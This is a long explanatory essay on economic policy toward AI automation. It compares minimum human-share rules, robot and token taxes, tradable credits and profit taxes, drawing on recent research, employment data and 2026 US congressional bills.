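The clearest economic argument for a share rule is that both owners and workers would gain if the law required people to do at least 65 percent of the work, so that every firm automated 35 percent of its tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the firm passes on to its rivals. They do not analyse a share rule, but it would lead to the same amount of automation as the tax when all firms are identical.

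### What the result depends on

The twofold gap holds only while AI is hard to integrate, a caveat Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas added in the June 2026 version of their paper. If the last task cost $50 to integrate instead of $100, separate firms would automate everything and cooperating firms 70 percent. At $30, cooperating firms would automate everything too. Workers would still lose their wages, but a share rule could no longer raise profits and would be a costly way to share income. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

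The trap is worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs $80 a task and is free to integrate. Each firm saves $20 by automating a task, and the industry loses $35 in sales. In any industry with at least two firms, every firm automates everything, and together they lose $15 on each task. A share rule also costs firms least when AI saves them little, so both considerations favour a rule where AI is slightly cheaper than people and weigh against one where it is far cheaper.

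The best human share in this model, like the job-maximizing share, falls as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of AI in the first example fell from $30 to $10 a task, the cooperative rate would rise from 35 to 55 percent, and the best human share would fall from 65 to 45 percent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax their other assumptions one at a time:

- **Replaced income.** If displaced workers recovered all their lost income, the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a share rule would make that worse. The authors consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.
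- **Owners' spending.** The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. If they spent half their profits there, seven firms would behave like four, and would automate 61 percent of tasks instead of 65.
- **Falling wages.** Lower wages shrink the saving from automation, which makes firms automate less. But the gap closes completely only if pay falls almost to the cost of AI, and workers would then be poor even if they kept their jobs.
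- **New firms.** Free entry does not cure the problem. It often adds competitors, and with more competitors each firm bears less of the loss it causes.
- **More productive AI.** If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm also automates to take sales from its rivals. When all of them do so, nobody gains market share, and the gap widens.

Firms over-automate most in industries with many competitors, and firms in those industries are often small. A share rule that exempts small firms would therefore miss some of the firms where the problem is greatest, and it would cover dominant firms, which have less reason to over-automate.

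The model also leaves out much of what automation does for customers. Each firm's output is fixed, so a firm whose costs fall cannot expand and hire, which removes the productivity effect. When demand falls, the price drops until customers buy the same quantity as before, so some of what firms lose is a gain to the remaining buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages but do not count that gain. They acknowledge, for the case of more productive AI, that their measure understates how much people can consume.

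They also discuss a deeper objection. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In a frictionless economy, the extra saving would push interest rates down until other people borrowed and spent the money. Demand would then shift elsewhere instead of disappearing, and they accept that there would be no case for a corrective tax. Their argument therefore depends on something that prevents this adjustment, and they name two possibilities. Interest rates may already be too close to zero to fall far enough, or displaced workers may be unable to borrow against their future earnings. They make this part of the argument in words and have not yet included it in the model.

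### One town, two outcomes

A single region cannot rely on interest rates to restore its demand, because the whole country has the same rates. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models such a region, where law offices, design studios and similar firms already use AI. Each firm chooses between keeping a full team to work with the AI and letting the AI take over most of the team's work. A firm with a full team earns more on each dollar of sales, but it must pay the team even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI by use, and that money leaves the region.

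Suppose a full team costs $1 million a year and earns 20 cents more on each dollar of sales than AI does. Automation would cut the payroll by $750,000. Clients outside the region spend $3.5 million a year on each type of service, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

If every firm keeps its team, each sells $4 million. The team adds $800,000 in margin, more than its payroll, so no firm wants to automate. If every firm automates, each sells $3.625 million. Rebuilding a team would then add $725,000 in margin but require $750,000 in wages, so no firm wants to rebuild. Both outcomes are stable, but firms earn more when they all keep their teams. If an automated firm keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before payroll, its profit is $1.2 million when every firm automates, compared with $1.4 million for each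 firm when they all keep their teams.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, every firm wants to automate regardless of what the others do, so only a lasting policy can hold automation down. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary policy is enough because firms keep their teams voluntarily once the region has recovered. They propose that automated firms pay firms with teams until the teams are back, which requires no public money. A temporary minimum human share could probably also work, either by stopping the loss of teams or by forcing firms to rebuild them together, although rebuilding costs money and is not always worthwhile.

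The argument applies to a limited range of cases. With the numbers above, both outcomes are stable only if automation removes between about 73 and 80 percent of the payroll. Below that range firms keep their teams without any rule, and above it they automate even when everyone else has a team, so a temporary rule would only postpone the change. The model assumes that people working with AI earn a better margin than AI alone. As unaided AI improves, that advantage shrinks, and automation becomes the only stable outcome at lower levels of displacement. Finally, the region loses the fees because the AI supplier is elsewhere. A country with its own large AI companies would lose less.

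### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation* (2024), reach a similar conclusion without relying on competition between firms for customers. When firms automate an occupation, pay in it falls, and workers move to other occupations slowly. Some go through unemployment or retraining, and their old skills are worth less in the new job. They expect to earn more later but cannot borrow enough until then. They therefore value income in the first years more, relative to later income, than firms do, because firms discount future profits at the market interest rate. Firms ignore this difference and automate too fast.

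The remedy is to slow automation while workers move to other occupations, and then stop intervening. Using US data on pay by occupation since 1980, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that half of automation would happen within 16 years without intervention, and that it should take 22. A tax on automation would start at about 5 percent, reach 7 percent after a decade and fall to roughly zero by year 25.

In their published paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that slowing automation would give workers in automated occupations the equivalent of a 0.80 percent rise in consumption. Other workers would lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent. The overall gain would be 0.20 percent, compared with 4 percent in their 2022 working paper. These figures suggest that slowing automation mainly moves income towards displaced workers and makes the economy as a whole only slightly better off. But AI may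 spread faster than the machines and software of the past 40 years, which would leave workers less time to move to other occupations and probably raise the gain.

A fixed share rule fits this argument poorly because it would still restrict automation in year 40, after the displaced workers had found other jobs or retired. A share that started high and fell on a published schedule would come closer to what Beraja and Zorzi recommend.

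### Entry-level work as training

Junior lawyers learn to advise clients by reviewing contracts, and junior consultants learn judgment by doing the analysis. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026), Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues model an economy in which people learn only from the tasks they do, and learn faster when more tasks are left to them. Those with enough skill become managers, who use the same technology that automates tasks to create new ones. The skills are useful throughout an industry, so a firm that gives its juniors work to learn from gets little of the benefit when they leave. No single worker can prevent automation by accepting lower pay, because one worker's pay is too small to alter a firm's decision.

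If workers can learn enough on the job, an economy can settle into either of two stable situations. In one, firms automate little, juniors learn quickly, and there are many skilled managers. In the other, firms automate most or all entry-level work and few people acquire the skills to manage. Afrouzi and colleagues call the extreme case, where nobody learns, a human-capital trap. Firms earn about the same profit in both situations, so workers bear nearly all the harm from the second. Cheaper technology improves the first situation, because managers can create more tasks for juniors to learn from, but it pushes the second towards the trap.

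Direct evidence for the mechanism is thin. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who randomly assigned people to use AI and found that it reduced the skills they gained. They call this evidence preliminary.

The model by Afrouzi and colleagues supports protecting junior work much more strongly than it supports a general share rule. They warn that a blanket tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create tasks. They would instead tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize the creation of new ones at the same rate. A share rule implicitly taxes AI work, so it would have the same defect as a blanket tax if the law counted using AI to create tasks as AI work. It could also fail to protect juniors, since a firm could meet a 40 percent share with experienced staff alone. A rule meant to prevent the loss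 of training would have to count trainees separately.

### Job losses so far

The demand argument assumes that AI displaces many people and that they do not soon recover their income. So far the data show no displacement on that scale. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

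Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and they did not cut base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, as we would expect if the training argument is right.

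Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Iscenko and Millet (2026) judged the diagnosis flawed in January, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues were reporting a 16 percent decline from a more complicated estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede in their August revision that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the estimates weaken after an adjustment for education, and that the gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. They reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. They still describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof of cause. Other researchers, cited in a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

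Evidence from other countries is mixed. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused a fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

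Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years and did not expect to cut their prices much. If the firms are right, the productivity effect will replace few of the lost jobs, and a stricter share rule would keep adding jobs.

US employers announced 142,393 job cuts that they attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 2.6 times as many as in the same period of 2025, according to the Challenger figures in Giella's report. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm says that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI too, not only technology companies. The total is about one US job in a thousand, and it depends on the reasons employers choose to give. It also leaves out jobs that firms never fill, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found most of the change. A share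 rule could cover those jobs, unless it counted only current staff.

Some models predict much larger losses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2026) model AI that learns from workers and can then replace them. Fitted to US data, their model implies that AI triples productivity and cuts employment by 23 percent, with half of that loss in the first five years. They conclude that governments should subsidize jobs at risk from AI. They also find that plausible assumptions produce cycles and several possible paths, so the 23 percent loss is one possible outcome.

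Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a weakness in the economy that would become visible if profits fell while firms were laying off large numbers of people. They do not claim that this is already happening. Until it does, the demand argument supports preparing a rule more than imposing one. The training argument is more urgent, because the young people firms are not hiring now would be the experienced staff of the 2030s.

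### Standing and bargaining power

Many people would want to protect jobs even if automation made everyone richer. A job gives people a routine, colleagues and a recognized place among others, and a payment from the state may not replace these. It also gives them power, because an employer that needs its workers has to listen to them, and so does a government that relies on their work and taxes. If firms and governments could do without most people, those people would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms in their model would never share profits with workers voluntarily, so any sharing would have to come through politics.

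A share rule would give workers some of that power by law. In the earlier example, an hour of work costs $30 from a person and $6 from AI. Without a rule, the firm could respond to a strike by having AI do all the work, and would save money. With a 40 percent minimum, it could not lawfully run the AI alone, so a strike by all its staff could stop the business. Workers would gain less power if the law measured the share over a year, and none if it suspended the rule during strikes.

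Critics reply that only people in the protected jobs would have this power, while customers, including people without such jobs, would pay for it through higher prices. Employers could also replace strikers with other people, perhaps easily if the work needed little skill. The jobs might not bring much standing either, since an employee who knows that a machine could do the work for a fifth of the cost, and that only the law prevents it, may not feel needed. Some of the disabled people working on Japan's rented farms may be in a similar position.

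Supporters can answer that a basic income would also depend on a legislature, and that workers can defend their position better than scattered recipients of a payment because they meet every day and can strike together. This answer is strongest where workers still do something the firm values. A rule that kept people in such work would protect their standing as well as their pay, but a rule that firms could satisfy with idle staff would protect only their pay.

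## Taxing automation instead of fixing the number of workers

Supporters of an automation tax often agree that firms left alone automate too much, for instance because each firm ignores the customers that other firms lose when it replaces workers. But they think a tax would do less damage than a minimum human share, because firms that gain little from a machine would go back to people, while firms that gain a lot would pay the tax and keep the machine.

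### A robot tax that ends

Most economists who study robot taxes ask whether such a tax would help a government support people whose pay automation has cut. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) gives the best-known answer. In its model, routine workers do tasks that robots can also do, while non-routine workers become more productive as robots get cheaper. A "robot" is any input that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones, so the term includes software.

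As long as firms use both robots and routine workers, routine pay equals the cost, including tax, of a robot that does the same work. A 5 percent robot tax therefore raises routine pay by 5 percent. With the paper's parameters, it also lowers non-routine pay by about 5 percent.

Economists usually advise against taxing automation. A 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should not tax the goods firms use to make other goods. But the theorem assumes that the government can tax different kinds of worker at different rates. In practice, governments can observe people's earnings but not their earning ability. If support for low earners is generous, a non-routine worker can work fewer hours, earn the same income as a routine worker, and collect the support too. A robot tax makes this less attractive by narrowing the pay gap between the two, so the government can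 give routine workers more. A small tax barely reduces output, so some tax is better than none.

The tax is temporary because people in the model choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and cannot switch during their four-decade careers. Older routine workers chose before robots became cheap, and the tax helps the government support them. The government offers future routine workers less support so that more young people train for non-routine work. Once the older routine workers retire, nobody is tempted to pass for a routine worker, so the tax no longer serves a purpose.

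| Decade starting | Best tax if robot prices fall at the past rate | Best tax if they fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 2038 | 0.6% | 0% |

Faster progress in automation raises the tax at first. It also ends the tax sooner, because taxing very cheap robots wastes more output and efficient firms want fewer hours from routine workers anyway. Rebelo and colleagues estimate the overall gain from the tax at 0.21 percent of consumption. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent, and older non-routine workers lose about as much.

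A 5.1 percent tax would barely change what firms do. In the earlier example where the cost of AI rose evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $60 for the hardest, it would lift the human share from 50 to about 52 percent. In the claims office, it would raise the price of using AI for the paperwork from $4 to about $4.20 a claim, still far below the $20 a person costs.

Other estimates are no larger. Thuemmel, whose model separates office work from manual work, put the best US robot tax at 1.8 percent if people cannot change occupation and 0.86 percent if they can. Rebelo and colleagues report that Costinot and Werning, who allow for a whole range of workers, also find that a small tax is best. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) puts the best rate at zero, because the harm from discouraging investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. But its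 July version compares long-run steady states, and Rebelo and colleagues also arrive at zero in the long run, so the dispute is about the decades before then.

The case for ending the tax depends on young people being able to see which occupations are safe and train for them, so it applies less well to AI than the case for starting the tax. So far AI seems to have hurt mainly young people in office occupations, many of whom trained for work that looked safe. When Rebelo and colleagues fix the mix of skills in advance, the best tax is higher and approaches zero only gradually. They also point out that the plan depends on a promise not to bring the tax back, which a later government would want to do to support its own older routine workers.

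### AI and office pay

It may be best to tax robots while subsidizing AI, or the reverse. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, use the same reasoning about pay gaps, but assume that AI competes more with cognitive workers than with manual ones. While cognitive work pays better, AI narrows the gap, so the government should subsidize AI and tax ordinary machinery. Once AI has cut cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidize machinery and manual work. A basic income would not change either result. The paper gives no tax rates, but its authors think this switch could be needed soon.

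By this reasoning, requiring a minimum share of human workers today would penalize AI too early. But the model gives all cognitive workers the same wage, so it cannot show that junior analysts may be doing worse while senior ones are not.

Kleven and Zidar (2026) use a task-based model in *Automation and Optimal Taxation* to show that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026). More progressive taxes would redistribute income through the tax on earnings, which governments already know how to collect.

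### The tilt in the tax code

A separate argument for taxing machines is that governments already favour them. The US taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5 percent, and software and equipment at 5 percent, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). If each tax is added to cost, a person who would do a job for $90 before tax costs the firm about $113, while a $100 machine that does the same job costs $105. The firm buys the machine, although the person would have used fewer of the economy's resources.

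Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. With these reforms, an additional automation tax would help, because automating tasks that are barely worth automating saves firms little and still displaces workers.

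These gains come from tasks where people and machines cost nearly the same. In the claims office, removing every tax on labour would cut the cost of a person's paperwork from $20 to roughly $16 a claim, but the AI would still cost only $4. Where AI is that much cheaper, taxing labour and machines equally would not keep people doing the work.

Bill Gates makes this argument and adds one about revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates recently called for a tax on AI tokens and robots, saying the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and that governments will need money if fewer people pay income tax. Rebelo and colleagues reject the revenue argument because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

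Bastani and colleagues find that automation's effect on government budgets depends on how much governments spend on public services. In their main scenario for the European Union, automation raises output by 12 percent. Budget deficits still grow by nearly one percent of the economy, because income moves from labour to capital, which governments tax less, while voters want public services to keep growing. If governments froze services at their present level, deficits would shrink by 1.5 percent of the economy.

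### When firms differ

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a larger tax than any of these, because they are trying to stop firms from destroying one another's sales. In the notation used earlier, w is the wage for a task, c the cost of AI, d the sales the industry loses for each automated task, N the number of firms and k the cost of integrating the last task. With a tax of t on each automated task, a firm automates

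(w − c − t − d/N) / k

of its tasks. A tax of t = d(1 − 1/N) makes each firm bear the whole loss it causes, so firms automate only as much as they would if they cooperated. In the earlier example, with a $100 wage, AI at $30 and $35 of lost sales, the tax is $35 a task in an industry with very many firms and $30 in one with seven. Either way, firms automate 35 percent of their tasks. A 65 percent human share does the same when firms are identical.

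The government needs to know how much harm an automated task does to set the tax, and to set a minimum share of human workers it also needs to know how much firms save by automating and what integration costs them. Either policy requires it to observe how much each firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think records of AI purchases are making this easier.

The tax and the share rule have different effects when firms differ. Suppose there are very many firms, and AI costs $10 a task at half of them and $50 at the other half, so the average is still $30. With a $35 tax, firms with cheap AI automate 55 percent of their tasks and firms with expensive AI automate 15 percent, which again averages 35 percent. A 65 percent share rule would make every firm automate 35 percent. Firms with cheap AI would give people work that a machine does for much less, and firms with expensive AI would automate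 tasks that people do almost as cheaply. The industry would lose $2 a task compared with the tax, even though each firm would respond sensibly to the rule.

Tradable credits would remove this loss. A firm would earn a credit for each task that people do beyond the required share, and a firm below the share would buy credits to cover the gap. In the example, the price of a credit would settle at $35. For every 100 tasks, a firm with cheap AI would automate 55 and buy 20 credits for $700 from firms with expensive AI, which would keep people on 85. This is the same pattern the tax produces, and the government would not need to know any firm's costs.

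### Who holds the money

These measures differ most in who gets the money. The table shows the government's revenue per task and the change in profit per task compared with no automation.

| Policy | Firms with cheap AI | Firms with expensive AI | Average firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16.00 | −$12.00 | $2.00 | $0 |
| $35 tax, government keeps the revenue | $2.88 | −$11.13 | −$4.13 | $12.25 |
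| $35 tax, revenue returned equally to all firms | $15.13 | $1.13 | $8.13 | $0 |
| 65% human share at every firm | $13.13 | −$0.88 | $6.13 | $0 |
| 65% human share with tradable credits | $15.13 | $1.13 | $8.13 | $0 |

Workers as a group earn $75.50 per task under each of the four policies, compared with $51 with no policy. Firms do exactly as well with tradable credits as with an automation tax whose revenue the government returns to them equally. If the government keeps the revenue, the average firm does worse than with no policy, which would make the tax hard to pass even though firms and government together gain. Firms with cheap AI do best with no policy, so they have a reason to oppose all four.

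The revenue could go to displaced workers instead. In this example, paying them $35 for each automated task would replace half of the $70 in income that they do not otherwise recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on a mix of short-term payments and longer-term retraining. As workers recovered more of their income, they would spend more, so each automated task would do less harm and the tax could fall. A share rule raises no money for such payments or retraining.

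Credits have their own problems. Firms such as the cleaning contractor in the earlier example could sell so many surplus credits that the price fell to zero. To prevent this, the government would have to set a separate share for each industry, or give credits only for human work beyond a firm's past level. Firms could also earn credits for idle employees whom inspectors accepted as working. And human work would become concentrated in the firms with the worst AI. That is efficient, but people who want to protect junior jobs or workers' bargaining power may care which firms employ people.

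### When nobody knows what AI will cost

A legislature has to choose a tax or a minimum share of human workers before it knows how cheap AI will become. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 article by the economist Martin Weitzman, analyses this kind of choice. A tax fixes the price of automating and lets firms choose how much to automate, while a share rule fixes the amount, whatever that costs.

Suppose all firms are alike again and the government expects AI to save $70 a task, so it sets either a $35 tax or a 65 percent human share. If AI instead saves $90, firms automate 55 percent of their tasks under the tax, as they would if they cooperated. The share rule holds them at 35 percent, which costs the industry $2 a task. If AI saves only $50, cooperating firms would automate 15 percent. Firms would do the same under the tax, while the share rule would again cost the industry $2 a task.

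The tax does so well here because each automated task does the same $35 of harm, however many others there are. That may not hold. A few displaced workers can usually find other jobs, but if thousands lose the same kind of job at once, they compete for the same vacancies. In Weitzman's analysis, applied to this case, the average advantage of the tax is

σ²(k − b) / 2k²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the saving from AI is, and b is how fast the harm from one more automated task rises as firms go from automating nothing to automating everything. The tax is better if the cost of integration rises faster than this harm (k is greater than b), and the share rule is better if the harm rises faster.

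In the example, integrating AI costs $1 more for each further percentage point of tasks automated. Suppose the harm also rose, by $2 for each point. If AI saved $90, the best level of automation would be about 42 percent. The tax would allow 55 percent, which would cost society $2.67 a task compared with the best level. The share rule would hold automation at 35 percent, at a cost of $0.67 a task. Banerjee and Wang describe a regional economy in which harm rises abruptly once enough firms have automated, which favours a share rule.

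A tax also works badly when a firm's tasks are all alike. In the earlier example, where a person cost $30 an hour and AI cost $6 for every task, a tax of $23 an hour would leave the firm fully automated, and a tax of $25 would lead it to replace all its AI with people. No tax would reliably produce a mixture, and a small change in the price of AI could make the firm switch entirely from one to the other. A rule requiring a 40 percent human share would keep the share at 40 percent despite such changes.

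If only the harm from automation is uncertain, that uncertainty favours neither a tax nor a minimum share of human workers, since firms ignore the harm under both. But the harm may rise with the amount firms save by automating. AI that becomes cheaper because it has become more capable may also leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move to. A fixed tax would then allow the most automation when automation did the most damage, which is a reason to prefer a minimum share.

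A tax suits industries where firms vary a lot and displaced workers can easily find other work, while a share rule suits work where AI does everything about equally well and job losses could happen quickly. A government could also combine them by enforcing a share rule with a fine for each missing hour of human work, which acts like a tax once paying it is cheaper than complying.

### The bills in Congress

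The main token tax bill in Congress would impose a much smaller tax than those in these examples. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026. The House referred it to its Education and Workforce and Ways and Means committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. They would pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process (the fragments of text in which AI companies measure usage) or 3 percent of what customers pay for their AI services, including some deals with related companies, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment, on a measure that includes discouraged workers, is 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that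 level.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. It would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to hire people in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. A person would have to perform the main duties of each job funded by the grants, although the tax itself would not set a minimum share of human workers.

Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) also presents the tax as a way to save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage that companies get when they automate. At the starting rates, this effect would be tiny. The claims office spends $360,000 a year on AI paperwork, so a 3 percent tax would be $10,800, less than a fifth of the salary of one of the 30 workers the AI replaces. The tax would have to be 400 percent to make the AI as expensive as those workers. The bill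 would do more through the jobs it funds, but funding each $60,000 job would take the tax on $2 million of AI sales.

Linking the tax rate to unemployment partly addresses Weitzman's problem, because automating would become more expensive as the harm grew. But the rate would rise only after people had lost their jobs, and it would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill with no co-sponsors to create an AI Horizon Fund. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that three taxes on the largest technology companies would finance the fund: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI usage measured by the data it generates, and one on AI firms' "excess profits". Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The money would support small businesses,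 pay for training that leads to jobs that depend on judgment, trust and physical presence, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous pay for 26 weeks. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, benefits at that level would cut the harm from an automated task from $35 to $12.50 while they lasted, so they would partly substitute for an automation tax.

In the US, a tax on automation would probably be easier to pass than a share rule. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A share rule would probably need 60 votes in the Senate.

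### What to tax

Critics object that legislatures cannot tax robots because they cannot define them. Rebelo and colleagues define a robot by its effect on workers. That works in a model, but a tax inspector could not apply it by examining the technology, since the same software can replace one employee and help another. South Korea avoided this problem by reducing a tax credit for automation equipment, which its law already defined.

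Tokens look easier to count because, as Casar argued in The American Prospect, AI companies already track usage to bill their customers. But *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that a token is an accounting unit inside a company and has no fixed value. Different models break the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies by language. A fixed charge per token, such as the one the investor Mark Cuban has proposed, would reward companies for fitting more text into each token. The paper favours a tax on model revenue instead. Casar's bill avoids the problem by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number, with revenue as the alternative tax base.

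*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the fullest case for a token tax. The tax would be a percentage of the price, charged at the point of sale, with separate rates for different families of models. Because it applies where the customer is, an AI company could not avoid it by running its computers in a low-tax country. This matters because, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), taxes on AI companies would drive profits into tax havens unless governments cooperate.

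To stop companies from under-reporting, Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check token counts. If that failed, the government would charge the average for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. They concede that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, so enforcement today would need the inspections.

They prefer to tax tokens rather than computing operations. If a company halves the computing needed to produce the same text, a tax on operations falls by half, although the AI displaces as much work as before. But the percentage tax they propose has a similar weakness. If the price of the claims office's AI fell from $4 to $1, a 3 percent tax would fall from 12 cents to 3 cents a claim. The hidden charge in a share rule instead grows as AI gets cheaper.

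Firms that run downloaded models on their own computers are a bigger gap in the tax, because nobody bills them for using the models. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments track advanced chips. Casar's bill would make such a firm pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so the tax office would have to establish why a job disappeared. New York has so far failed to establish this through its layoff notices.

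The biggest weakness of their proposal for protecting jobs is that it would tax only final consumption. Irwin and colleagues deliberately exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The claims office would pay no tax on its paperwork system, and neither would most firms that replace employees with AI. The tax would raise money from people who use chatbots at home without changing firms' decisions about staff.

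A share rule that counts workers has an advantage over a tax because it needs no definition of AI. It loses that advantage if it counts tasks or computing hours, because someone must then decide what the machine did. In Faivre and Cen's example, that question can extend to whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model.

### Taxing profits instead

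A tax on profits avoids most of these definitions, but it does not change the decision to automate. If a firm saves $16 on a claim by using AI, a 25 percent tax leaves it $12, so automating still earns more than keeping the person. Provided the firm can deduct all its costs, the tax takes the same fraction of profit either way, and the more profitable choice stays the same. Kelly's tax on excess profits would work this way. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that large AI companies give the government half their shares would also leave the decision unchanged, because a one-time levy does not depend on what firms do afterwards.

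This is a failure for anyone who wants firms to keep people, but it is the tax's main attraction for anyone who mainly wants to share the gains, because the tax raises money without making firms less efficient. The claims office saves $1.44 million a year by automating. If it kept the saving as profit, a 25 percent tax would raise $360,000 a year, or $12,000 for each of the 30 people it no longer employs. The Casar tax would raise $10,800 in total. If competition forced the office to pass the saving on to its customers, there would be no extra profit to tax.

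## The case for letting firms automate and supporting workers

Many economists think governments should let firms produce as cheaply as they can and then share the gains. In their view, a minimum human share rule protects workers but reduces what the economy produces. They would rather give direct help to people who lose their jobs, through benefits, wage top-ups and subsidies, and pay for it out of the extra output.

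### Production efficiency

An economy produces efficiently when it cannot make more of one thing without making less of another. This matters to workers as well as customers, as the claims office shows. If a strict rule kept people on all of the office's paperwork, a claim would cost $40, and the 30 people who do the paperwork would keep their $60,000 salaries.

Now suppose the office automates the paperwork and passes the whole saving on to customers, so that a claim costs $24. The 30 people find other jobs that pay $40,000, which is also what their new work is worth. The government then taxes each claim by $6.67, which raises $600,000 a year, and pays each of the 30 a $20,000 supplement. Each of them again has $60,000 a year, while customers pay $30.67 a claim instead of $40 and save $840,000 a year. The saving is possible because the 30 people now produce $1.2 million of other things,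 and the AI that does their old work costs only $360,000.

The 1971 theorem by Diamond and Mirrlees, which economists often cite against robot taxes, generalizes this argument. Households care about the prices they pay and the income they keep. A government that can tax every product and every kind of work can set both, whatever methods firms use. If firms used a wasteful method, switching to a better one would create a surplus that the government could give to someone without making anyone else worse off. The best policy therefore avoids waste in production, even when the government wants to redistribute a great deal.

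### Where the conditions fail

The proof holds only if the government can target taxes and payments very precisely. In the example, it must pay $20,000 to each former claims clerk and to nobody else, but it cannot easily tell who would have kept a job without AI. Supporting everyone with low earnings instead would encourage some better-paid people to work less, which is the problem that small robot taxes are meant to ease.

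The government must also be able to tax profits. If the office's owners keep the $1.44 million saving and book it in a low-tax country, the money for the clerks has to come from people who gained nothing from the automation. A tax on sales, like the token tax, is harder to avoid, but it only applies to gains that people spend.

Pay must be free to adjust as well. The office automates whenever AI costs less than the $20 per claim it pays a person to do the paperwork. But the clerks would produce only $40,000 a year elsewhere, or $13.33 for each claim they now handle, so the economy gains only if AI costs less than $13.33 a claim. If AI cost $15, clerks who accepted $45,000 a year would keep their jobs, which would be efficient. If their pay did not fall, the office would dismiss them and the economy would be worse off. A share rule could prevent such dismissals. If AI costs $4 a claim, the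 economy gains a lot whether or not pay adjusts.

Finally, people need time to find other work. If the 30 clerks spent a year unemployed, the economy would lose $360,000 that year, counting their free time as worth nothing. Once they found work, it would gain $840,000 a year, making up the loss in about five months. Replacing all their pay in the first year would cost $1.8 million, more than the office saves, so a government would have to borrow or find money elsewhere. The economy would be permanently worse off only if the clerks' new work was worth less than $12,000 a year each. The case for free automation therefore depends heavily on whether displaced people find work and how much that work is worth.

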